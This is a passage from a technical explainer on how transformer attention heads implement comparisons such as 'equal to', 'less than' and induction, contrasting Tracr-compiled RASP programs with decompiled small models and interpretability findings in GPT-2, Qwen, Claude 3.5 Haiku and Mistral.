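The first head stores the preceding token at each position. Suppose the input is 14 23 6 9 and the model has just produced the first 14 of its copy:

| position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 14 |
| `prev` | – | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP |

At position 6, the second head attends to the key whose `prev` is 14. Only position 2 matches, so the head retrieves the token there, 23, which is the correct next token. At SEP, the head retrieves the first token of the string, and an output bias towards EOS ends the copy. Researchers call this two-step mechanism an induction head, and earlier theoretical work had proposed the same program for this task.

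A programmer could compile these two lines with Tracr almost unchanged, but the trained weights must differ from Tracr's because the model can't produce score tables of high enough rank. Its stream has 64 dimensions and each layer has one head, so no table of scores can have a rank above 64. The identity matrix for the task's 150 tokens has rank 150, and the shifted identity for 150 positions has rank 149. Adding a constant to each row, which the softmax ignores, changes these ranks by at most 1. The learned tables can therefore only approximate Tracr's matrices. Copying only requires the right key to get the highest score, which takes very few dimensions, as the quadratic score showed.

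The researchers also published the tables from before the replacement, which show the same diagonals less clearly. Replacing them with the exact matrices raised the share of correctly copied strings from 93% to 100%, so the imperfections left after pruning had caused some errors. Match accuracy rose only from 92% to 94%. This is puzzling, because the original model copies at least 99% of strings correctly, and two systems that are both nearly always right should nearly always agree.

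The task of copying in reverse order shows how strict the library is. One decompiled model's table looks much like an identity matrix, but no library matrix passed the accuracy test, possibly because of how the model treats special tokens. "Equal to" did pass on the same task for a model with a different number of layers.

Other programs contain comparisons that the library lacks. For the language of strings made of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, a head learned "not equal to", so 0s attend to 1s and vice versa. The program uses this comparison to detect that a string has already changed symbol too many times.

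### Two ways to learn an "and"

If tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbours may not, one equality test is no longer enough. For example, if the input is 1 2 1 3 and the copy so far reads 1 2 1, the last token is 1, and both 2 and 3 follow a 1 in the input. The model also has to check the token before the last one, which is 2. The correct key is the 3, because only it has a 1 immediately before it and a 2 two places back.

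Tracr's designers considered two ways to combine selectors over different variables: adding their score matrices, or having an MLP join the variables into one. The decompiled programs include both, and both come from the same training run. At step 3,300, a second-layer head adds two selectors:

```
same_last   = select(prev, tokens, ==)
same_before = select(prev2, prev, ==)
```

Here `prev2` is the token two places back. Their sum acts as an `and`, as in the previous section. The program matches the model on 99% of inputs.

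By the end of training, an MLP in the first layer had taken over the combination, joining the current token and the two before it into one variable. With 16 symbols, that variable has at least 4,096 possible values, and a single table in the next layer compares them. The match is somewhat poorer, at 91%. Accuracy hardly changed between the two points, so the change in mechanism was not visible in the loss. Lindner and colleagues did not add this method to Tracr because it needs so many dimensions, but gradient descent seems to have found it anyway. A trained MLP doesn't have to give each combination its own dimension in the residual stream, and the 4,096 dimensions exist only in the decompiled program.

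### Sorting with a graded comparison

In the sorting task of *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, the model writes out the sorted list one number at a time. Given BOS 10 15 4 9 SEP, it continues with 4 9 10 15 EOS. In Weiss and colleagues' task, by contrast, all positions output their tokens of the sorted string at once. When the model writes one number at a time, it only has to find the smallest number larger than the one it has just written, so it never has to work out where a number belongs in the list.

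No RASP predicate expresses this, because whether 15 is the next number after 9 depends on whether the list contains a 10. Weiss and colleagues had described a theoretical extension, `select_best`, that could express it by keeping only the highest-scoring of the selected positions. They needed it for a shorter program for matching parentheses.

The trained model has one layer with one head, and its table of scores does something similar. For each query, the scores are highest for keys slightly above the query and fall off as the keys get larger. Keys at or below the query all have similar, lower scores. The published matrix is a heatmap, so the following scores are invented to illustrate it. Let a key $k$ larger than the query $q$ score $4-0.2(k-q)$, but never less than 0, and let every other key score 0. When the model has just written 9, the context is BOS 10 15 4 9 SEP 4 9, and the weights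 are

| | 10 | 15 | 4 (twice) | 9 (twice) | BOS | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| total weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The head adds these up into a vector with one entry for each number. An MLP then picks out the largest entry, and the model outputs 10. A compiled "greater than" would give 10 and 15 a weight of 1/2 each, leaving the MLP to find the smaller of the two. In the trained model, the slope in the head's scores already gives 10 more weight than 15. The compiled sorting program needs equal weights for "less than" because its head has to count.

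After the model writes 15, no larger number is left, and the model uses the resulting empty row as its signal to stop. In the example, all ten positions score 0 and share the attention equally, so no entry stands out, and the MLP outputs EOS in response to this flat vector. An appendix to the paper shows that EOS is also the top output when much of the attention falls on BOS, which would be closer to Tracr's method for rows that select nothing.

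The head has 256 key dimensions for 150 numbers, enough for any table, including an exact triangle, so the graded table does not result from a shortage of dimensions. It isn't an accident of one training run either, since all ten models trained from different seeds generalised, decompiled and had the same pruned structure, and their matrices and biases had an average correlation of 0.96. However, the match is weaker than for copying. It fell from 95% to 90% during the final simplification, and 90% only just meets the criterion.

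The model sorted 97.8% of inputs of up to 50 tokens correctly but 100% of longer ones, which fits this account. A likely reason is that longer lists are denser. If a list contains 10 of the 150 numbers, neighbouring numbers are about 14 apart on average, compared with about 1.5 if it contains 100. In a denser list, the next number lies closer to the query, where the scores are highest. The invented scores do not distinguish a next number 20 or more above the query from one below it. Success on longer lists is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation for sorting than it would be for copying, because greater length makes this comparison easier.

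### When only the key's size matters

Sorting needs the query because the right key changes with every step, but the largest number in a list is the same for every query. A head could find it with the score $\beta k$, where $\beta$ is again the inverse temperature. Its score table would have identical rows and rank 1, as in the library's ramp.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task, which they call Max-of-K, where K is the list length. They wanted to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy without running it on every input. Lists of four numbers, each with 100 possible values, give 100 million inputs. A table of scores for every query and key has only 10,000 entries, or 100 if the score depends on the key alone. A proof that relies on such regularities can be much shorter than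 a check of every input.

For the score $\beta k$, the main step of such a proof fits in a few lines. Suppose that the model outputs the number with the most total attention. The hardest list has one copy of the maximum $m$ and $K-1$ copies of $m-1$. Each of these copies gets $e^{-\beta}$ times the weight of $m$, so the output is right if

$$(K-1)\,e^{-\beta}<1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta>\ln(K-1).$$

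$\beta$ has to exceed 1.10 for lists of four and 2.94 for lists of 20. At $\beta=1$ and $K=4$, the three copies of $m-1$ together get 52% of the weight and the maximum gets 48%, so the model would give the wrong answer on such lists.

A trained table only roughly follows a formula like this. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random seeds and four values of K. They found that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter limits, and that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding. They call the main obstacle compounding structureless errors. If the deviations from the simple pattern have no pattern of their own, a short proof must assume the worst case for each, and these allowances add up from one part of the model to the next.

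A decompiled program for counting upwards mixes the two kinds of score. Given 12 16 SEP, the model continues with 12 13 14 15 16 EOS. A matrix at the output turns each number into the next one without any attention, so the heads only have to find where to start and when to stop. In a one-layer model, numbers attend to larger numbers, and SEP attends to the smaller of the two given numbers. One head computes its scores by adding a table that depends on both query and key to a vector that favours large keys whatever the query. Favouring large keys would be enough to find the final number, 16, because it is always the largest in the context, but to stop there the model must also detect that it has reached that number.

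In a two-layer model for the same task, the row for SEP comes from the library's ramp. The ramp is named "increasing" and printed as "k is last", but its given formula decreases along the keys. The formula matches the program's behaviour, in which SEP picks the smallest number.

A comparison can also be spread over several heads. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) followed a one-layer model during training as it learned to sort lists of numbers. The model had no MLP to sharpen the attention layer's output. By the end of training, its heads were organised in two main ways. In vocabulary-splitting, different heads handle different ranges of numbers. In copy-suppression, which they relate to a mechanism in GPT-2, a head lowers the predicted probability of a token it attends to.

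They regard both arrangements as simpler than one in which several heads handle overlapping ranges. Vocabulary-splitting appeared with and without weight decay, which penalizes large weights and which many researchers think leads to simple solutions. Features of the training data also affected which arrangement the model learned. With vocabulary-splitting, a comparison can't be read from any single head's weights, because no head's table is complete. A head that handles small numbers may have arbitrary entries in the rows for large ones, because another head determines the output there.

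### Why learned selection stays soft

Tracr separates selected from unselected keys by a score of 100. A trained head has a gap that depends on its weights, and any fixed gap becomes less effective as inputs get longer. If the highest and lowest scores in a row differ by $\Delta$ and the row has $n$ positions, no position can have a weight of more than

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n-1}.$$

The limit is reached when one position has the highest score and all the others have the lowest. It gives

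| positions | $\Delta=5$ | $\Delta=10$ | $\Delta=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.9996 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.69 | 1 |

The entries in the last column fall short of 1 by less than $10^{-39}$. With a gap of 100, the limit would drop to one half at about $2.7\times10^{43}$ positions.

The scores of a trained head cannot grow to make up for a longer input. In the first layer, a finite vocabulary gives a finite table of token scores, so the differences between them are bounded. In later layers, layer normalisation limits the length of the vectors and therefore the size of the scores. The weight on any single position must then tend to zero as the input length $n$ grows, because keeping it constant would require the score difference $\Delta$ to grow with $\log n$.

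Training puts little pressure on a model to build a much larger score gap than its training inputs require. If a position has attention weight $a$, the weight changes at a rate of $a(1-a)$ as the position's score rises. This rate is 0.09 at a weight of 0.9 and 0.001 at a weight of 0.999, so the gradient shrinks as the selection gets sharper. At Tracr's gap of 100, it is practically zero, so gradient descent could hardly change such a head, let alone reach it from a soft one. However, a model's parameters tend to grow during training, which pushes somewhat toward larger gaps, and Weiss and colleagues cite this growth in support of their all-or-nothing selectors.

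Because of the logarithm, this weakness is also hard to detect with moderately longer test inputs. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the right position among 50, and all other positions have the same score. The gap between the right position's score and the others is then about 6.1. With 150 positions, the greatest length in the decompilation experiments, the weight is still 75%, and an MLP that picks the largest entry will find the right token. With 1,000 positions the weight is 31%, and with 10,000 it is 4%. Even 4% can be enough if the remaining weight is spread over many different tokens. If all the wrong positions hold the same token, that token gets more weight than the right one once there are more than 441 wrong positions.

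Learned weights can also be uneven where equal ones would work. A decompiled model that checks parentheses nested at most four deep averages over the whole input with equal weights, and an MLP compares the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The models for depths 2 and 12 give opening and closing parentheses different weights, and later steps of the program correct for the imbalance. The model for depth 2 still made no errors on inputs of up to 150 tokens. Other researchers had found such uneven patterns, which may cause errors on much longer inputs.

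Some of this softness is incidental. In the copying model, replacing the learned tables with library matrices scaled by 10,000 made the copies more accurate. The same change would probably break the sorting model, which signals the end of the list by spreading attention over keys with nearly equal scores. After multiplication by 10,000, a difference of 0.01 between two of those scores would become 100, and the head would put all its weight on one number. The MLP would then output that number again instead of ending the list.

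## Comparisons in pretrained language models

Language models are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, and this training doesn't specify which comparisons to make. Researchers have found that the models make some comparisons in their attention scores, as a RASP program does. But in the best-studied cases of "greater than", attention heads only retrieve the numbers, and MLPs compare them.

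### "Greater than" in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 makes sense. Their score was the total probability of the years after the start year minus that of all the others. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered 99 would score even higher, so they also measured how sharply the probabilities rise at the start year. The year just after it was on average 6.0 percentage points more likely than the year just before it.

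To find the parts of the model responsible, they used path patching. They changed the start year to 01 for one component at a time, and only along a chosen route to the output, while the rest of the model still received the real year. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours all years after 01, so the model makes more mistakes. The search led to a circuit of seven heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs of the last four layers, 8 to 11 (counting from 0). They tested the circuit by giving the real year to only part of the model:

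| receives the real start year | score |
|---|---|
| whole model | 81.7% |
| only the circuit | 72.7% |
| everything except the circuit | −36.6% |

At the end of the sentence, the heads attend to the start year and write that same year into the residual stream. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the probability of every later year, while MLP 11 raises it for roughly the first 50 years after the start year. MLP 8 affects the output mainly through these three MLPs.

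The output of MLPs 9 and 10, plotted with a row for each start year and a column for each end year, forms a triangle like the truth-table matrix of "greater than". No single neuron can produce this triangle, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of raised and lowered years, which gives a table of rank 1. Hanna and colleagues added up the outputs of the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons and got a rough triangle, which became sharper as they included more neurons.

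However, this task doesn't really test whether attention can do the comparison, because a RASP predicate compares the values at two positions, and the candidate end years are possible outputs that don't occupy any position. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the query-key matrices of three of the circuit's heads into orthogonal parts, and several of the parts in head 1 of layer 9 direct attention to the start year. The paper describes one head's pattern as a strategy for "operand comparison", but it measures how often the start year gets the most attention, which only shows that the heads find the number.

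GPT-2 small uses much the same circuit for prices and for rising sequences of years. It also wrongly uses the circuit when a sentence gives the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, and it still predicts a later year. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability.

### Comparing two numbers in the prompt

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 28 layers, completes sentences of the form "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Here too the MLPs compare the numbers, even though both are in the prompt and an attention head could compare them directly.

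One head in layer 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is, and copies its size. The residual stream at the second number then contains

$$x=v_1f_1(y_1)+v_2f_2(y_2),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly orthogonal directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are functions that need not be linear. Six MLP neurons in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the numbers or compare them within such ranges. Six more in layer 15 help to combine the results into one answer for the whole range.

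Hindupur and colleagues tested this account by copying activations from one run into another. When they copied them from a run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10, the model answered 3 instead of 60. The activations therefore record which *position* holds the larger number, and the model looks up the number afterwards. Copying only the two-dimensional part of the stream spanned by $v_1$ and $v_2$ was enough to change the answer, but it had much less effect if the 12 neurons stayed frozen. These experiments show that the mechanism is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model needs it, since other routes might produce the same answer.

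Simple arithmetic suggests why an MLP suits this task. An attention score can't express "less than" for numbers stored in single dimensions, but an MLP can, because it works on a sum. Once both numbers are at the same position, two ReLU units can compare whole numbers $q$ and $k$ of any size:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(q-k)-\mathrm{ReLU}(q-k-1)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }q>k\\0&\text{if }q\le k.\end{cases}$$

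For 7 and 4 this gives 3 − 2 = 1, and for 4 and 7 it gives 0 − 0 = 0. An attention head needs far more dimensions to compute an exact "less than", but its task is also harder because it must compare the query with every position at once. Qwen's neurons also work on a sum, though less cleanly than these two units.

Given three numbers, Qwen marks at each number after the first whether it is the largest so far. MLPs write these marks into the residual stream, and a later head attends to the position of the answer. Someone who looked only at this head's attention pattern might conclude that the head compares the numbers, because the pattern doesn't show the MLPs' earlier work. Hindupur and colleagues haven't worked out how the head uses the marks.

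### A comparison inside the attention score

Claude 3.5 Haiku compares two numbers in its attention scores when it decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that each newline token holds the width of the line before it, and that every token holds the number of characters so far in its line. Attention heads that they call boundary heads attend from the current token to the newline when the count is slightly below the width.

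The model represents the counts from 1 to 150 as points on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. It doesn't store the count or the width in a single dimension, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to the same limit that makes Tracr reject numerical keys and queries. The query-key matrix of a boundary head rotates the count curve relative to the width curve, so that a count of $i$ lines up with a width of $i+\varepsilon$ for some small offset $\varepsilon$.

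A circle shows how a rotation can compare numbers. Place every number $n$ at an angle of $2n$ degrees and rotate the counts by $2\varepsilon$ degrees. For a width of $k$, the score is then $\cos(2^\circ d)$ with $d=k-i-\varepsilon$. It is highest when the count is exactly $\varepsilon$ below the width, and it needs only two key dimensions, but the peak is blunt. Averaging it with a second circle that turns three times as fast sharpens the peak and creates a smaller one further away:

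| distance $d$ from the preferred gap | 0 | 5 | 25 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one circle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.50 |
| two circles | 1.00 | 0.93 | −0.11 | 0.25 |

Claude's curve produces similar secondary peaks, which the softmax mostly suppresses. One boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets, usually about three per layer.

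These heads compute "equal to" with a shift, which needs few dimensions even in a compiled head. Checking whether the next word still fits requires a "less than" comparison, for which Claude adds the number of remaining characters and the length of the predicted word, much as Qwen adds the quantities it compares. The two quantities lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

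### "One before" and "equal to" in trained heads

Some attention heads in language models approximate the two comparisons in the copying program that a small model learned: "key position = query position − 1" and "key's previous token = query token". Elhage and colleagues identified a circuit of two such heads, a previous-token head followed by an induction head, in a two-layer model without MLPs, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). Olsson and colleagues later linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

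The usual test for induction heads uses text in which the only way to predict the next token is to find an earlier token equal to the current one. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a sequence of 50 random tokens and averages the attention from each token to the one that followed its previous occurrence. If no token occurs twice within the sequence, a compiled head would score almost exactly 1 on the second copy.

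Attention is much messier on ordinary text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended on four novels. About 60% of the attention went to "sink" tokens such as the beginning-of-sequence token. Oskin proposes that a head attends to a sink when it has nothing to return, which would make sinks a learned counterpart of Tracr's BOS term. At the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention over the last 64 tokens did more harm than removing the head.

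Of the remaining attention, 8.1% went to the previous token and 1.7% to the token after the current token's most recent earlier occurrence. The previous token was the largest of Oskin's 12 categories for 214 heads. But the median head's largest category held only 23% of its attention outside the sinks, so few heads apply mostly a single test.

The scores also reflect how *much* of the preceding text matches. Oskin divided the attention on each key by the head's average attention at that distance, so 1 means no preference:

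| tokens that match before the key | all heads | head 0 of layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 21 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 176 |
| 3 or more | 4.6 | 147 |

A compiled head that tests one token gives all matching keys the same score, regardless of the tokens before them. The trained heads attend more to longer matches, which is closer to the sum of several equality tests that the Tracr paper proposes for `and`. The census covers one model and one kind of text, and it counts attention to the right key as a hit even if something other than the match caused it.

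Attention heads sometimes match on something other than the token itself, such as its sound. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The head matches the sound at the end of the line, then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, and finds a few in each model that seem to do both.

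An induction score doesn't divide heads neatly into two groups. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. In seven of 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score didn't overlap. But in most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

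### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To find out what a head like the one for "gleam" compares, researchers need more than its attention pattern. The method of Kamath and colleagues starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are the features, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as "first name". Suppose feature $i$ has direction $u_i$ and is active with strength $a_i$ at the query position and $b_i$ at the key position. The attention score is then

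$$s=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,G[i,j]+\text{remaining terms},\qquad G[i,j]=u_i\,W_{QK}\,u_j^T.$$

The remaining terms contain a constant bias and whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Researchers sort the products by size to find the pairs of features that contribute most.

$G$ plays the same role as the truth-table matrix. In a compiled model, the features would be the one-hot dimensions, all strengths would be 0 or 1, and apart from the BOS term, the score would be a single entry of $G$. In a language model, many features are active at once with different strengths, so the score is a sum over many entries, some of them negative. The dictionary used for HeadVis has 10 million features, so $G$ would have 100 trillion entries. That is too many to write out in practice, so researchers look only at the features active on a particular prompt.

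For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" with "Sue" when it next reaches "Aunt Mary". Two kinds of pair contribute to the score:

| | key: "token after Mary" | key: "name of aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| query: "Mary" | strong | weak |
| query: "name of aunt or uncle" | weak | strong |

Kamath and colleagues conclude that the table of contributions has rank at least 2. A key that passes both tests gets both contributions, as in a compiled `and`. But nothing here corresponds to Tracr's raised BOS strength, which stops a key that passes only one test from attracting attention.

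Even the previous-token step can depend on what the tokens mean. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", the heads that bring "Aunt" to the "Sally" position respond mainly to a first name at the query and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key. Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis, so position may also matter.

The clearest case of a head that checks whether two things match comes from the question "The color of a banana is yellow?" Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that. The table shows how the feature pairs change the heads' scores.

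| query and key features | concordance heads | discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| yellow and banana | raise | lower |
| red and banana | lower | raise |

In the question about a yellow banana, researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, but only in the queries of the concordance and discordance heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help check "18+5=23", where a query feature for numbers five apart interacts with the 5.

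A programmer could write the banana test as a RASP predicate with a table of fruits and colours. Tracr would compile it into one head, which attends to the BOS token when the test fails. Claude instead has concordance heads for "fits" and separate discordance heads for "doesn't fit". The difference is visible in the query-key matrices even without looking at the features, because their eigenvalues are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. Tracr's table for "equal to" is the identity matrix, which has only positive eigenvalues.

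The method explains scores but not how the softmax weighs positions against each other. A head may attend to one token because a feature pair lowers another token's score, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space of queries and keys into a few low-rank components and try to interpret each one.

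### Beyond the chosen prompts

None of these studies estimates what share of a language model's comparisons takes place in attention. Most of them start from a task the researchers picked, in one model, and the results can depend on the prompts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that circuits found with one sentence template don't always carry over to paraphrases, and that different altered prompts can lead to different circuits. Hanna and colleagues, for example, altered their prompts by replacing the start year with 01. The method proposed in *Beyond Patching* doesn't need altered prompts, but it uses only a head's value and output matrices. It can identify an important head without showing what the head compares.

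A head can also make several unrelated comparisons. Luger and colleagues studied how a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku measure line width behaves on ordinary text. It also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for years suggested that it would do this for any year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

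In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) have language models write Python functions that take a sentence and predict the attention pattern of a head in GPT-2 small or Llama-3.2-3B. Some heads have no function that describes them well.

A comparison that is easy to demonstrate in controlled sentences may be hard to recognize in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one is abroad. In 98% of the sentences, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. The head's query for a country points away from its keys for that country's cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head reverses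 the sign, as Tracr can do to compile `not`. In ordinary text, though, the head sometimes attends between places in the same region when there is no odd one out, and it also responds to some passages that aren't about places.

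## Models between compiled and trained

Tracr's weights are easy to read partly because they differ so much from those of a language model. Most of them are zero, every variable has its own dimensions, and each compiled model runs only one program. An interpretability method might succeed on a compiled model only because of these features. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that have more realistic weights but still make comparisons known in advance.

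### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream as a simple way to make a compiled model less transparent. The rotation spreads each value over many dimensions but leaves all attention scores the same. They tested a stronger change, which compresses the stream from $D$ dimensions to a smaller number $d$. A $D\times d$ matrix $W$ compresses everything a layer writes, and its transpose $W^T$ expands the stream again when a layer reads it. The compiled weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only $W$, which is the same at every layer.

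A vector $x$ thus reaches an attention head as $xWW^T$. With $P=WW^T$, the score becomes

$$s(x_q,x_k)=x_q\,P\,W_{QK}\,P\,x_k^T.$$

The entry $P[i,j]$ measures how much the compressed directions for dimensions $i$ and $j$ overlap. For a rotation, $P$ is the identity, so nothing changes. If $d$ is less than $D$, $P$ has rank at most $d$, so it can't be the identity and some values must overlap or shrink.

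How much this matters depends on the predicate. Suppose three token values share a plane, with directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees, while the BOS token and the constant keep their own dimensions. $P$ then has 1s on the diagonal for these values and −1/2 elsewhere, and the truth tables turn into these scores (before scaling by the inverse temperature):

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1.5&-0.75&-0.75\\-0.75&1.5&-0.75\\-0.75&-0.75&1.5\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{equal to}}\qquad
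\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}-0.75&0&0.75\\0.75&-0.75&0\\0&0.75&-0.75\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{less than}}$$

"Equal to" still works, but "less than" becomes a cycle in which query 1 selects key 3, query 2 selects key 1 and query 3 selects only key 2. The BOS token doesn't prevent this because it scores 0.5 and every row contains a 0.75.

Training can avoid such arrangements if they increase the loss. The loss is

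$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x),\hat f_W(x)\big)+\sum_i\big\|h_i(x)-\hat h_{W,i}(x)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $f$ and $\hat f_W$ are the outputs of the original and compressed models, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_{W,i}$ are their outputs at layer $i$. The first term is the cross-entropy for categorical outputs and the squared error for numerical ones. The second term encourages the compressed model to follow the original layer by layer. Neither term includes the attention weights, so the loss constrains a comparison only through what the head writes.

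For `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", compression reduced the stream from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance, but performance got worse below 6. Lindner and colleagues examined $W$ in an 8-dimensional version and found that the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own dimensions, although "x" and `is_x` overlapped somewhat because they carry nearly the same information. The compressed model dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program only has to distinguish from "x". Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions of greatest variation, did not single out the useful variables.

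This program compares positions, and those positions shared dimensions. The proof for "less than" showed that exact averages over the model's five positions need a score table of rank at least 4. That would leave two of the six dimensions for everything else, so the smallest model that works probably computes the "at most" comparison only approximately.

### How the sorting program changed

The compressed version of `sort_unique` sorts almost perfectly, but not in quite the same way as the compiled model. Lindner and colleagues compared the two models' layer outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and it stayed at about 0.8. They traced the difference to `target_pos`, each token's place in the sorted output. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seems to store it as a number in a single dimension.

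The encoding can change even though the weights of the MLP that computes `target_pos` stay fixed. The MLP still produces a one-hot vector for each target, and multiplying the vector for target $t$ by $W$ gives the corresponding row of $W$. If these rows lie along a line, a row's position on the line represents its target as a number.

This makes it unclear how the second attention head tests whether a key's target equals the query's position. With a numerical key, a head can favour only the largest or the smallest target, so it must also use something else to place the tokens in between. It might use the token itself, since larger tokens tend to have later targets and the compressed directions may overlap. The layer outputs alone aren't enough to determine which information it uses.

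The program is therefore no longer exact ground truth for the compressed model. If an interpretability method correctly identified `target_pos` as a number in that model, a check against the program would mark the answer wrong and would mark the incorrect answer "one-hot vector" right. High accuracy does not reveal the problem. Lindner and colleagues found it by inspecting the layers, which a known program was supposed to make unnecessary.

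It also happened with a fairly restrictive method. The loss penalized differences between layers, and changing the strength of that penalty gave similar results. Using a separate projection for each layer, or training other weights too, might make the model more realistic but would give it more freedom to depart from the program. Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also an opportunity to learn which encodings neural networks tend to use.

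### Learning the predicate matrix

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) keep the comparison readable by restricting what training can produce. For each attention head, training selects one variable for the queries, one for the keys and one to copy. The head writes its result to its own dimensions, as in Tracr. It also learns a predicate matrix, a table of 0s and 1s with exactly one 1 in each row, so each query value matches one key value.

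Heads that copy categorical values use hard attention. A query reads from the nearest matching position, or from the BOS token if nothing matches. Other heads count matches, much like RASP's `selector_width`.

Gradient descent can't adjust entries that are either 0 or 1, so Friedman and colleagues train a probability for each possible choice. They draw soft samples from these probabilities and lower a temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 so that the samples approach 0s and 1s. After training, they keep the most probable choice for each row and translate the model into a Python program that behaves identically.

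In a small example, the input alternates letters and numbers, as in "a1b2b2a", and the model has to return the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier. With two layers of one head each, the model learned to do this perfectly. Its trained tables encoded "one before" on positions and then "equal to" on letters, the same two comparisons as in the copying program.

In the learned table for "one before", however, position 9 mistakenly attends to position 0 instead of position 8. Position 9 is the last of the ten input positions, so no later position could use what its first head retrieves, and there was no reason for training to correct the entry. A truth table read from a trained model can therefore describe that model exactly and still contain rows that don't reflect the comparison the model usually makes.

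### Why "less than" does not fit in one head

In the "less than" table for the tokens 1, 2 and 3, the row for query 3 has two 1s, which the restriction forbids. Recoding the tokens with an MLP first wouldn't help, because each query would still match a single value of the recoded key variable, and the head would select every token with that value. Any two queries would then select either the same tokens or entirely different ones. With "less than", query 2 selects {1} and query 3 selects {1, 2}, which overlap without being equal.

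Several counting heads can together count the tokens smaller than each query. In the first head, each query $q$ matches the key $q-1$, in the second it matches $q-2$, and so on. A query without a suitable key matches a value that never occurs, so its count in that head is zero. Adding the counts from all heads gives the number of smaller tokens. This takes seven heads for eight token values, but three are enough if MLPs recode the tokens first. One of the three counts keys in the lower half of the values for queries in the upper half, and the other two do the same within each half and within each quarter.

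Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their restriction makes "less than" difficult to express. In preliminary experiments they allowed several 1s per row, and the models performed about as well but were harder to understand. The restriction makes a head's table short enough to read, but it excludes a comparison that the usual sorting program needs.

### What the learned sorting programs do

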